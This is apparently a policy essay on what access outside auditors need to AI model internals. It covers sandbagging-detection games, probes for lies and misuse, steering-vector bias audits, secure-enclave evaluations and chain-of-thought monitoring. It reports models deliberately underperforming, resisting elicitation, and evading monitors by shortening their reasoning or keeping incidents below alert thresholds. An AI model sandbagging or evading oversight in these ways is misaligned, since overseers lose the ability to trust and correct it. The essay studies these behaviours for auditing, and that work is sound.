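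Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the kind of mistakes that a weak model makes. Asked to count the 11 musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 and the small Llama answered 6. Honest models also drew suspicion. An automated analyst flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspiciously close to half. The blue team distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of that size to do better.

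Prompting did no better. The team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and looked for surprising improvements. Honest models often gained as much as the sandbaggers, and Cedar gained less than Yew. Having the models write the user's side of the conversation had worked well on models trained to keep a secret, but it did not get the sandbaggers to reveal that they were sandbagging. The red team had trained them to give worse answers, so they may have had no secret to reveal.

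Probes gave the best clue of the first phase. The blue team trained them to distinguish activations recorded while a model played an honest character from those recorded while it played a dishonest one, and Cedar's scores were high on many tests. But double negatives and repeated answer options also set off the probes, causing many false alarms on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high too, but not when the researchers later compared them with a larger sample of ordinary chats. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

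Fine-tuning was far more effective. For each test, the team took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task, trained the model being tested on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. Training on this one example raised Cedar's scores above the level its password unlocked. The team missed Oak because they ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. When they fine-tuned Oak after the game, its score on the hacking exercises rose by about 35 points, compared with 8 from prompting and 13 from the password.

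Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small Llama that the team used as a trusted reference gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. Most models became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

These gains make fine-tuning a poor test of whether a model is sandbagging, but they matter less if the auditor wants to know what the model can do. A thief or customer who fine-tunes Baobab also gets the extra 10 points, whatever the reason for its lower score. The tic-tac-toe result is different, because copying a sequence of moves is not an ability worth measuring. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing on tasks that the demonstration does not solve. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that catching sandbagging still matters,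 because sandbagging could be a sign of other kinds of deception.

### How far the result carries

The training example has to come from the right test. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak, which sandbagged selectively, had almost no such effect. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests revealed no hidden ability and lowered most scores.

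Auditors also need someone who can demonstrate the task, which is hard for open-ended work such as research. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. This fails if the model never makes a good attempt. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit this weakness. One learned to pick the shortest answer to every biology question, and its accuracy stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning. Another learned to answer wrongly, but reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%.

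Training on demonstrations restored abilities that reinforcement learning could not. A model that gave poor answers whenever a prompt carried an "eval" tag recovered fully after ten training steps on correct examples. For programming, about 100 steps on quality-filtered examples from a smaller model were enough. So the demonstrator doesn't have to be stronger than the model under test, as long as someone can pick out the correct answers. In these tests, a text monitor could also tell sandbagging models from honest weak ones, probably because the sandbaggers reasoned openly about underperforming.

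Editing activations may eventually do the same job without training. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, find the direction v in which a model's activations differ between honest and sandbagging answers. They then replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v

where v has length 1 and t is the value of h · v when the model answers honestly. This changes one coordinate and leaves the rest alone. In one model the coordinate was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and accuracy jumped at about +31. Setting the coordinate to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the lost performance, while setting it to +68 recovered nearly all. Across eleven password-locked models the method recovered 94% to 101%, matching fine-tuning.

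The edit needs a few recordings of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues often obtained with the password. An auditor without the password would have to find another situation in which the model does its best. The edit also failed on a model with a different protection, circuit-breaking, which diverts the activations again on every pass. Supervised fine-tuning was still the most widely adopted method in November, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

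People had trained all these models to hold back. A model that holds back because of its own goals may be harder to unlock, and it might perform well in training while continuing to sandbag elsewhere. Even so, fine-tuning is the strongest case for access beyond queries, since training on a single example achieved what 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes had not.

### Gradient-guided search for failures

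In 2024, Casper and colleagues considered gradient-guided attacks a clear advantage of white-box access because these attacks found failures faster than querying did and could find rare failures that ordinary test sets missed.

Much of that advantage has disappeared. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes a random search that matches or beats gradient-based methods. It still scores each attempt with a loss function, which ordinarily requires the model's next-word probabilities, so an auditor may need grey-box access to run it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a model with 14 billion weights, trained to attack other models, succeeded on about 90% of harmful test requests against GPT-4.1, an older closed model from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports automated red teaming at scale through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. *The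 Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that human testers were still the best source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, although they are expensive.

A regulator who wants to know whether members of the public can break a chatbot's safeguards has little reason to require access to gradients. The auditor may need the company to switch off its input and output filters, because queries through the public interface test the filters and the model together, but this is still query access.

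The case for white-box access is stronger when an attacker could obtain the weights, since they could then use gradients, edit activations and fine-tune the model. Le and colleagues point out that testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on what such an attacker could get out of the model. Tampering with the internals gives a more cautious estimate. Auditors should have the same access as the attackers they are worried about.

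### Probes as cheap alarms

Developers already use internal tools every day to watch for misuse. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes using probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Asking a second language model to check every request could double the cost of running the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the second model, because it reads activations that the main model has already computed.

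The team's best system combines the probe with a language model. It lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. Only the cases in between, about 8% of the total, go to the language model. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, though the margins of error are wide. Google has since put such probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

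According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company similarly uses a probe on Claude's activations to screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This takes about 1% extra compute. The accompanying conference paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that combining probes with external classifiers improved robustness and reduced compute.

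These probes work without anyone at either company explaining how the model represents a cyberattack, but they have ordinary engineering faults. Probes that Google trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of harmless words dilutes the signal from a harmful passage. Basing the result on the highest-scoring words helped, but neither this nor more varied training data did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

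An outside auditor does not automatically get the cost advantage of probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that simple probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors at a tiny fraction of the cost, assuming the activations are free, as they are for the developer. An auditor with a few thousand transcripts could afford to run a language-model monitor on all of them, so the lower cost of probes is by itself a weak reason to demand activations.

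A better reason would be that probes catch things a reader of the text cannot. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contained a knowing falsehood, then tested them on AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside their main one. Given one harmful step and one innocent step picked at random, the best probe gives the harmful step the higher score 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. The gap is small, and the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, which would have helped them.

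In a second, more telling test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one was lying, so the text alone could not separate them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in this setting, and the larger training set and more flexible probes seem to have made the difference. However, the goals were planted, as in the auditing games.

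*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that good scores on stored examples do not guarantee a useful alarm. If a probe with those rates screened 100,000 denials, of which 100 were lies, it would catch 94 of the lies and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Both companies therefore follow the probe with a second check. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had to ask the agents about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down in long sessions, and an auditor might not know to ask about one.

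### A bias audit with steering vectors

An ordinary bias test changes one detail of the input, such as an applicant's gender, and checks whether the answer changes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the model's activations instead. They find a direction in the activations that separates text the model associates with women from text it associates with men. Then they remove explicit mentions of gender from the test cases, shift the activations along that direction in small steps from −1 to +1, and record the answers. They measure the model's sensitivity to gender as the slope of the answers against the size of the shift. For race, they derive a second direction from texts in two dialects of American English.

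The experiments tested small open models, with seven or eight billion weights, on four simulated decisions: criminal verdicts, credit ratings, university admissions and medical diagnoses. Both kinds of test mostly found little bias in admissions and diagnoses, which is some evidence that steering does not produce bias wherever one looks for it.

The other two tasks gave different results. When the researchers changed the stated gender in credit applications, Llama 3.1's rate of "bad risk" predictions was only 0.7 points higher for men, while steering gave 5.1. In the verdicts task, Saul, a model trained on legal documents, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of the mainstream dialect, while steering gave 19.7. The two figures in each pair measure slightly different things. The first is a gap between two groups and the second is a slope, so readers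 shouldn't put much weight on their ratio.

To check whether the hidden bias was real, the researchers replaced the stated gender in the credit applications with first names, using US birth records to find what share of the babies with each name were girls. With only the most strongly male and female names, the gap for Llama 3.1 was 4.3 points, close to the steering result, and it fell to 1.3 points with a looser cut-off. For a model specialised in finance, changing the stated gender had suggested a bias against women, but names and steering both indicated a bias against men.

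This check supports the steering result but weakens the case for needing steering, because it uses only inputs and outputs. An auditor who thought to try strongly gendered names would have found most of the credit bias through queries. Steering was more precise, however. It shifted the influence of other details, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names shifted it by up to 0.07.

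The verdicts task has no such check, and its results conflict. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. Steering indicated the opposite for all four. Models trained to avoid open discrimination may overcorrect when a prompt mentions race, or the race direction may also capture something else, such as informal speech. A second steering vector, built from different texts, gave the same direction of bias but put Saul's figure at 4.6 instead of 19.7.

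Of the four uses, this one relies most on interpretation, since its result is meaningful only if the direction represents gender or race. The researchers did show that a name's position along the gender direction closely tracks the share of girls among people with that name. For now, the method is most useful for raising suspicions that an auditor then tests with better inputs.

### Who has to run the methods

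None of these uses requires the auditor to hold a copy of the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, every testing technique that works with full white-box access also works with de facto white-box access, in which the weights stay with the company. These uses often need even less access.

| Use | Least access that would do | What the developer could run on request |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An interface that trains a copy on the auditor's examples and lets her query it | Train the copy and run the tests |
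| Gradient-guided search | Gradients for inputs the auditor chooses | Run the search and hand over the failures |
| Probes | Activations from a few layers | Fit a probe to the auditor's labelled transcripts and return the scores |
| Steering for bias | Reading and changing activations at one layer | Build the vector from the auditor's texts and return the steered answers |

The sceptics are therefore right that auditors can usually do without the weights, but the reason is unrelated to the state of interpretability. Their argument also does not weaken the case for fine-tuning access. According to the AI Security Institute, the methods that showed promise in its game need deeper access than outside evaluators often get, and they cannot always train the model.

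Having the developer do the work is simplest when the developer finds a problem. If a search finds an input that breaks a safeguard, the auditor can test that input herself. A report of no problems is harder to verify, because a developer who trains for too few steps or searches half-heartedly will also report none.

The auditor can test for this by password-locking an open model herself, sending it to the developer as one of the models to examine, and seeing whether the developer's fine-tuning restores the locked ability. To test probes, she could slip transcripts with known answers into the batch. Neither check proves that the developer took the same care with its own model, so an auditor who wants to rely on a reassuring result should ask to run the fine-tuning herself.

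## What access costs and which forms cost less

Charnock and colleagues list the costs of deeper access for a developer but do not quantify them. They had little experience to draw on. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators do get direct access to weights, but that these are mainly people who work almost as employees of the developer. There are therefore only a few measured figures, for time and computing, and the other costs have to be inferred from how each kind of access works.

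### What the developer risks

The worst outcome for a developer is that someone steals the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief would get the model without paying for that training. The thief could also fine-tune away the model's safeguards, putting people outside the company at risk.

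Access raises the risk of theft most when it creates another copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that any organisation storing the weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. If five auditors hold copies as well as the developer, the chance of at least one theft that year rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. It is higher still if the auditors' security is weaker than the developer's.

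Trade secrets can leak without anyone copying the weights. Researchers have worked out the width of a closed model's layers from next-word probabilities, which count only as grey-box access. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues think an auditor might be able to use them to reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. Design details are valuable because better algorithms and architectures save computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

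A cap on outgoing data protects weights much better than it protects secrets. If the weights take up a terabyte and the auditor's machine can send out 100 megabytes a day, copying them would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Her notes and test results would fit easily within the cap, but she could also memorize a secret such as the width of a layer, which is a single number. Charnock and colleagues worry in particular about auditors who work for several developers and might unintentionally pass on what they know. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement, which works only if people keep to it.

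A good audit also produces new information that has to be kept secret. An auditor who fine-tunes a model and attacks its filters ends up with notes on how to get past its safeguards, and those notes would help an attacker as much as they help the developer.

Access also takes staff time, because someone has to build the interface, vet the auditors, monitor what they do and answer their questions. Companies may have nobody with the experience or time to do this. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditors and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything afresh.

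Time before release is the only burden of access with clear figures. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so following the Code would have added about three weeks. To give evaluators that extra time, a company must either delay the release or let them test a version that may differ from the one it ships.

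Deeper access can save some of that time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only replies needs about 1,000 attempts to see it once, and many more to measure the rate, while one who sees next-word probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single attempt. Some audit work need not delay a release. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders examine a training run while it is under way, according to MINT Research, which publishes digests of AI governance news.

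### What the auditor pays

Few people can fit probes, train SAEs and fine-tune large models, and the companies under audit want to hire them too. In the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team had 240 working hours for five models, or 48 per model, and still ran out of time to fine-tune one of them, Oak, on tasks that use tools. One person with a week's access has about 40 hours.

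Auditors also need funding that does not influence their conclusions. AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which the audited company pays but does not choose the auditor.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, mainly their tests. If test questions end up in a model's training data, its score means little. Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models, and another that found the resulting score inflation was greater in larger models. An auditor who sends her questions through the developer's interface reveals them to the developer, and she can't check whether the developer keeps a promise not to record them. For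 this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Developers can game a test if they know its method, just as they can if they know its questions. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and cut emissions only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. Tests of a model's internals are also at risk, because a developer that knew exactly which probe an auditor would use could train the model until that probe no longer flagged anything.

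Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires. Let P_E and R_M be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. The two sides have a **mutual privacy problem** when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs the model's activations, and the developer may need to see the test questions, because watching what the evaluator types is the obvious way to check that she is staying within the agreed limits. Most proposals for secure audits protect only the developer, and some even require the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

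### False assurance

An audit can harm the public if it sounds more conclusive than it is. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that an internal tool flags 40% of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the tool would pass all 900 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones, so 6.3% of the models it passed would be dangerous. A reader who believed that the tool caught 95% of dangerous models would put that figure at 0.6%. The tool would still reduce the risk from 10% to 6.3%, but a regulator or customer who relied on the lower figure could cause harm, for instance by dropping another safeguard.

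Internal tools are especially prone to this because their output looks like direct evidence. A sentence describing what a model was "thinking" is more persuasive than a table of test scores, even when nobody knows how often such sentences are true.

Readers could better judge how much to trust an audit if they knew how the auditors had worked. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the published evaluation reports it examined left out the level and type of access, the auditors' backgrounds and their conflicts of interest. Disclosing these things costs almost nothing compared with the other items here, and regulators and funders should require it for any access they demand or pay for.

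### Four ways to arrange access

The costs depend heavily on who runs the tools and where the weights are. Four arrangements cover most of the proposals.

| Arrangement | Main costs | What the auditor can check | What the parties must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the tools on the auditor's instructions | Engineers' time; the auditor reveals her methods | Any result the developer returns; she can reproduce a failure it reports | That the developer used the right model, made a real effort and reported everything |
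| The auditor works on site | Vetting, supervision and secure rooms; the developer may see her tests | Whatever the agreed scope covers, including follow-up questions to staff | That the machines run the model the public will get, and that the auditor will keep what she learns to herself |
| The auditor runs approved code on internals she cannot copy | Legal agreements, code review and a secure system; a new approval when the code changes | Anything the approved code can compute | The system that enforces the rules, and any code that a party could not inspect |
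| The auditor holds the weights | Another copy to protect; the auditor's own computers and security | Everything, as often as she likes, with her tests private | That the weights match the released model, and that the auditor can keep them safe |

Even an auditor who holds the weights can't tell from them alone whether the company is selling the same model. A company might submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that auditors and customers can check whether they have the same version. This would help under all four arrangements, if someone can verify that the identifier belongs to the model that is running.

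Giving an auditor a copy of the weights adds little over the other arrangements unless the auditor needs secrecy, unlimited time or freedom to try things without approval. An open-ended research project might need all of these. A pre-release audit rarely does, and it doesn't justify making another copy of the weights.

On-site work suits an investigation in which each answer raises another question. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and being on site did not help them with that question. Auditors should therefore negotiate the scope as hard as they negotiate access.

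### When the developer runs the tools

Developer-run analysis is the cheapest of the four and does not expose the model's weights, so a company can reasonably ask why outsiders need anything more. The company also knows its model better than any outsider. After METR, then called ARC, audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the approach.

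But outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for the result, and the developer would decide what counts as a finished job. Apollo Research, which would like to carry out such assessments itself, argues that developers already look for the failures that make a model less useful, and that outsiders matter most for the failures a company has least reason to look for. Also, if a probe gives a strange reading, the auditor will want to change the prompt and look again, which instructions written in advance don't allow.

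Spot checks can reduce the need to trust the developer. Suppose the developer reports 100 results and has misreported 10 of them. If the auditor picks 20 at random and reruns those tests herself, she has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the false results. She has to choose the 20 after the developer has reported all 100, because otherwise it could report only those 20 honestly. She gets most of the assurance of rerunning every test for a fifth of the work, but spot checks can't reveal that the developer should have run a test nobody asked for.

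Outsiders need some access, but less than supporters of white-box audits often ask for. The developer can run routine measurements, such as the same probes on every new version, and the auditor can repeat a sample of them. The auditor needs to run the tools herself when somebody will rely on a reassuring result, as with fine-tuning, or when she doesn't yet know what she is looking for.

Technology may eventually reduce the trust that developer-run tests require. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running safety benchmarks inside protected hardware, so that users can verify the model they are using is one that passed. They built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, could do something similar in software. Charnock and colleagues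 expect such tools will first have to become more efficient on large calculations.

### How an enclave keeps two sets of secrets

Protected hardware has had one serious trial with a commercial model. In August 2026, Google and several partners announced that they had run a "double-blind" evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the evaluator did not see the weights and Google was not supposed to see the questions.

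Google DeepMind supplied the model, and Google Cloud supplied the computer. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, supplied questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI ran the test and graded the replies. OpenMined, a nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software that handled the exchange. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

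The evaluation took place in a **secure enclave**, hardware that runs agreed code on data its operators cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the enclave uses them in two ways.

1. It encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key that exists only while it is running. Someone at the cloud company who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.
2. It produces a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a key that only that chip has. This signed statement is called an **attestation**. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and sends its data only if they match.

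An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud company, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes both figures, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to make sure the enclave is running that program, then sends their figure.

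This works because both millionaires can read the program. But a developer doesn't want to show an auditor the code that runs its model, and an auditor may not want to show her grading code. If Google's hidden code contained an instruction to copy the questions to another computer, the attestation would still confirm that this code was running.

PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. A program checks the hidden code against the list, so the auditor can approve code she cannot read, knowing that it uses only the listed functions. The enclave runs the job only when both sides have approved it, and they agree beforehand who gets the result.

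### What the double-blind evaluation cost

Protecting the computation seems to add little cost. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's tests of the same type of GPU, not from measurements in the pilot. NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdown on newer chips running an open model with 397 billion weights. If an evaluation needs $10,000 of computing, 5% adds $500, which is small compared with legal fees.

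Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now arranging legal agreements and reviewing code, but they do not report how much time or money this took. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff, so at least three departments took part. OpenMined also describes nearly a decade of work on PySyft by more than 400 contributors, funded by philanthropists and technology companies. Later users will not have to fund that development again.

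The only timing comes from a 2024 rehearsal described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though the model and data were public.

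The rehearsal also let the evaluator see the network's whole design, which would have been a problem with a real model. The 2026 method of hiding parts of the code was meant to prevent this.

### What the pilot did not secure

Trask and colleagues admit that the protection fell short of the design. Running Gemini entirely on functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary functions stayed in. As a result, the partners could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. For the code that could not be inspected, AVERI relied on Google's good faith, as it would have with an ordinary promise not to record the questions.

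The attestation had weaknesses too. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild it and get the same fingerprint, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

Google's double role makes these gaps more important. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. Google was both the cloud company and the company under audit, so AVERI needed protection from the company hosting the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the company cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This fairly describes the design, but a suspicious auditor could not have confirmed all of it. An auditor could ask for an enclave at another cloud company,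 as in the 2024 rehearsal, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. The developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's computers.

Enclaves can also fail in everyday use. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using the secrets. A marketplace for AI services then disconnected three providers, one of which apparently ran models only in enclaves. This does not show that the hardware failed, since a leak can occur in the software around it, but it is a reason not to assume that using an enclave guarantees secrecy.

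The other limit is scale. The pilot ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, which Google had made generally available about a year earlier. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as their next goal. The 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal information about a model.

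The public learned little about the model itself. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score.

### Extending the method to internals

AVERI ran a behavioural test inside an enclave, asking a model questions and reading its replies. The test is evidence about the cost of protecting weights and questions, but not about the value of reading activations, because nobody read any.

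The same design could run code that reads the model's internals, but approvals would be harder. In a behavioural test, the enclave releases replies that the developer would show any customer. In a white-box test, the developer also has to decide which facts about the model's internals may leave. A probe's score for each transcript reveals little. Full activations might help someone rebuild the model, so the developer would have good reason to withhold them. The risk of releasing a long list of SAE features falls somewhere in between.

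Interpretability work also involves many small changes. An auditor tries one layer, looks at the result and moves to another. In the 2024 rehearsal, everything except the computing took nearly 27 minutes. If each change took that long, 50 changes would require more than 22 hours of meetings, about half of a week's access.

An auditor and a developer could avoid most repeated requests for approval by agreeing on a set of permitted operations before the audit starts. For example, they might let the auditor record activations at any layer, fit classifiers to her own labelled transcripts inside the enclave, and take out only the scores. She could then change layers and examples without asking again, and the developer would still know the limit on what information could leave. A funder who wants to make white-box access cheaper could pay someone to write and test these operations on an open model,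 where a mistake would expose nothing confidential.

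## Asking for access now or waiting for better tools

If internal tools add little to a good behavioural audit today, a regulator could concentrate on behavioural testing and ask for activations once the tools have been shown to work. But access takes time to arrange, and a regulator that starts negotiating only when the tools begin to work will have to do without them until the contracts, legislation and secure systems are ready. Supporters of early access also argue that tools improve through use on real models, and that behavioural tests may become less useful while regulators wait.

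### The risk of fixing the wrong form of access

Early rules can require the wrong tool. In 2024, a regulator who wanted auditors to use the most promising interpretability tool might well have required sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Within a year, simple probes had outperformed SAEs at detecting harmful requests, but the law would still have required companies to pay for the weaker tool.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than people. A compulsory test of model internals could protect companies in this way if it rarely found anything and every company could advertise that it had passed. Rules can also come in the wrong order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the main requirements in OpenAI's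 blueprint for a federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state.

A legislature can avoid part of this problem by specifying the operations auditors may perform instead of the tools they may use. Auditors who may record and change activations, train classifiers on them and train a copy of the model can use probes, steering vectors and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and probably most of what researchers invent next. Casper and colleagues listed these operations in 2024, and the favoured tool has changed several times since. Such a list can still omit an operation, such as comparing a model with an earlier saved version, so the rule would need a review date.

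### Open models and the competition for auditors' time

Some evidence supports the claim that tools improve through use on real models. Tests on planted behaviours gave unreliable estimates of how well a tool worked, and Anthropic learned from its own models how misleading a feature's label can be. Researchers would have struggled to learn that from a model with one artificial flaw.

However, Anthropic's own staff made this discovery, and outside researchers have a good substitute for closed models in open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. Most of the experiments with probes, SAEs and activation oracles used such models, so researchers didn't have to negotiate for access. If the aim is to develop better tools, a funder will usually get more from researchers working freely on open models than from a few auditors with supervised access to a closed one.

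Once a tool works, practising on open models cannot shorten the delay before an auditor can use it on a closed model. Probes, SAEs and NLAs read the activations of one particular model, so she generally has to fit them again for each new model. She also has to choose a layer, and that choice determined whether NLAs worked in Anthropic's auditing benchmark. She can practise both steps on an open model, but she can't do them for the closed model until its developer gives her access.

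White-box access also uses money and people that could go to behavioural testing. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. A team that spent one of those days setting up probes would have lost a third of its testing time. Going by AuditBench, an agent with well-written prompts would have made better use of that day. Skilled auditors are scarce too. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that built the model.

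The objection that white-box access takes testers away from other work is strong for a short test before release. It is weaker when a regulator negotiates a right of access without using it yet, because the negotiation takes up lawyers' time rather than testers'. In either case, the value of any testing that access displaces should be counted against it.

### Reasoning text after GPT-6 Astra

Auditors could often do without activations because they had a model's chain of thought, as the two Mythos Preview cover-ups showed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text can be so informative because developers reward the final answer during reinforcement learning and do not directly grade the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If the chain of thought becomes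 less informative, the best behavioural audit gets worse, and internal tools have more room to improve on it.

The release of GPT-6 Astra brought this possibility to public attention. Six days later, on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing reports that changes at the company had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception". He asked what OpenAI had done to assess how two technical changes, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", affected oversight. Blumenthal used the episode to argue for his bill requiring independent audits.

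OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports him on monitoring. OpenAI found that a monitor was substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes less, sometimes almost nothing, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes at length, but it remains in two of the test settings, where a change to the prompt altered Astra's answers while its reasoning gave an unrelated justification.

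OpenAI also measured how far models can control the form of their reasoning. It gave them exam questions and told them, for example, to alternate capital and small letters while thinking. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. Developers want this score to be low, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it for its own purposes. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. But that question needed only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning on problems it has to work through.

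Blumenthal's claim that Astra concealed its thinking when it knew about a monitor is partly right. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which sometimes let it evade a monitor that had access only to that reasoning. But most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to evade detection. When a monitor built for the sabotage test had access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, Astra almost never evaded it. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did less well, and Astra sometimes kept an incident below the priority that alerts the security team.

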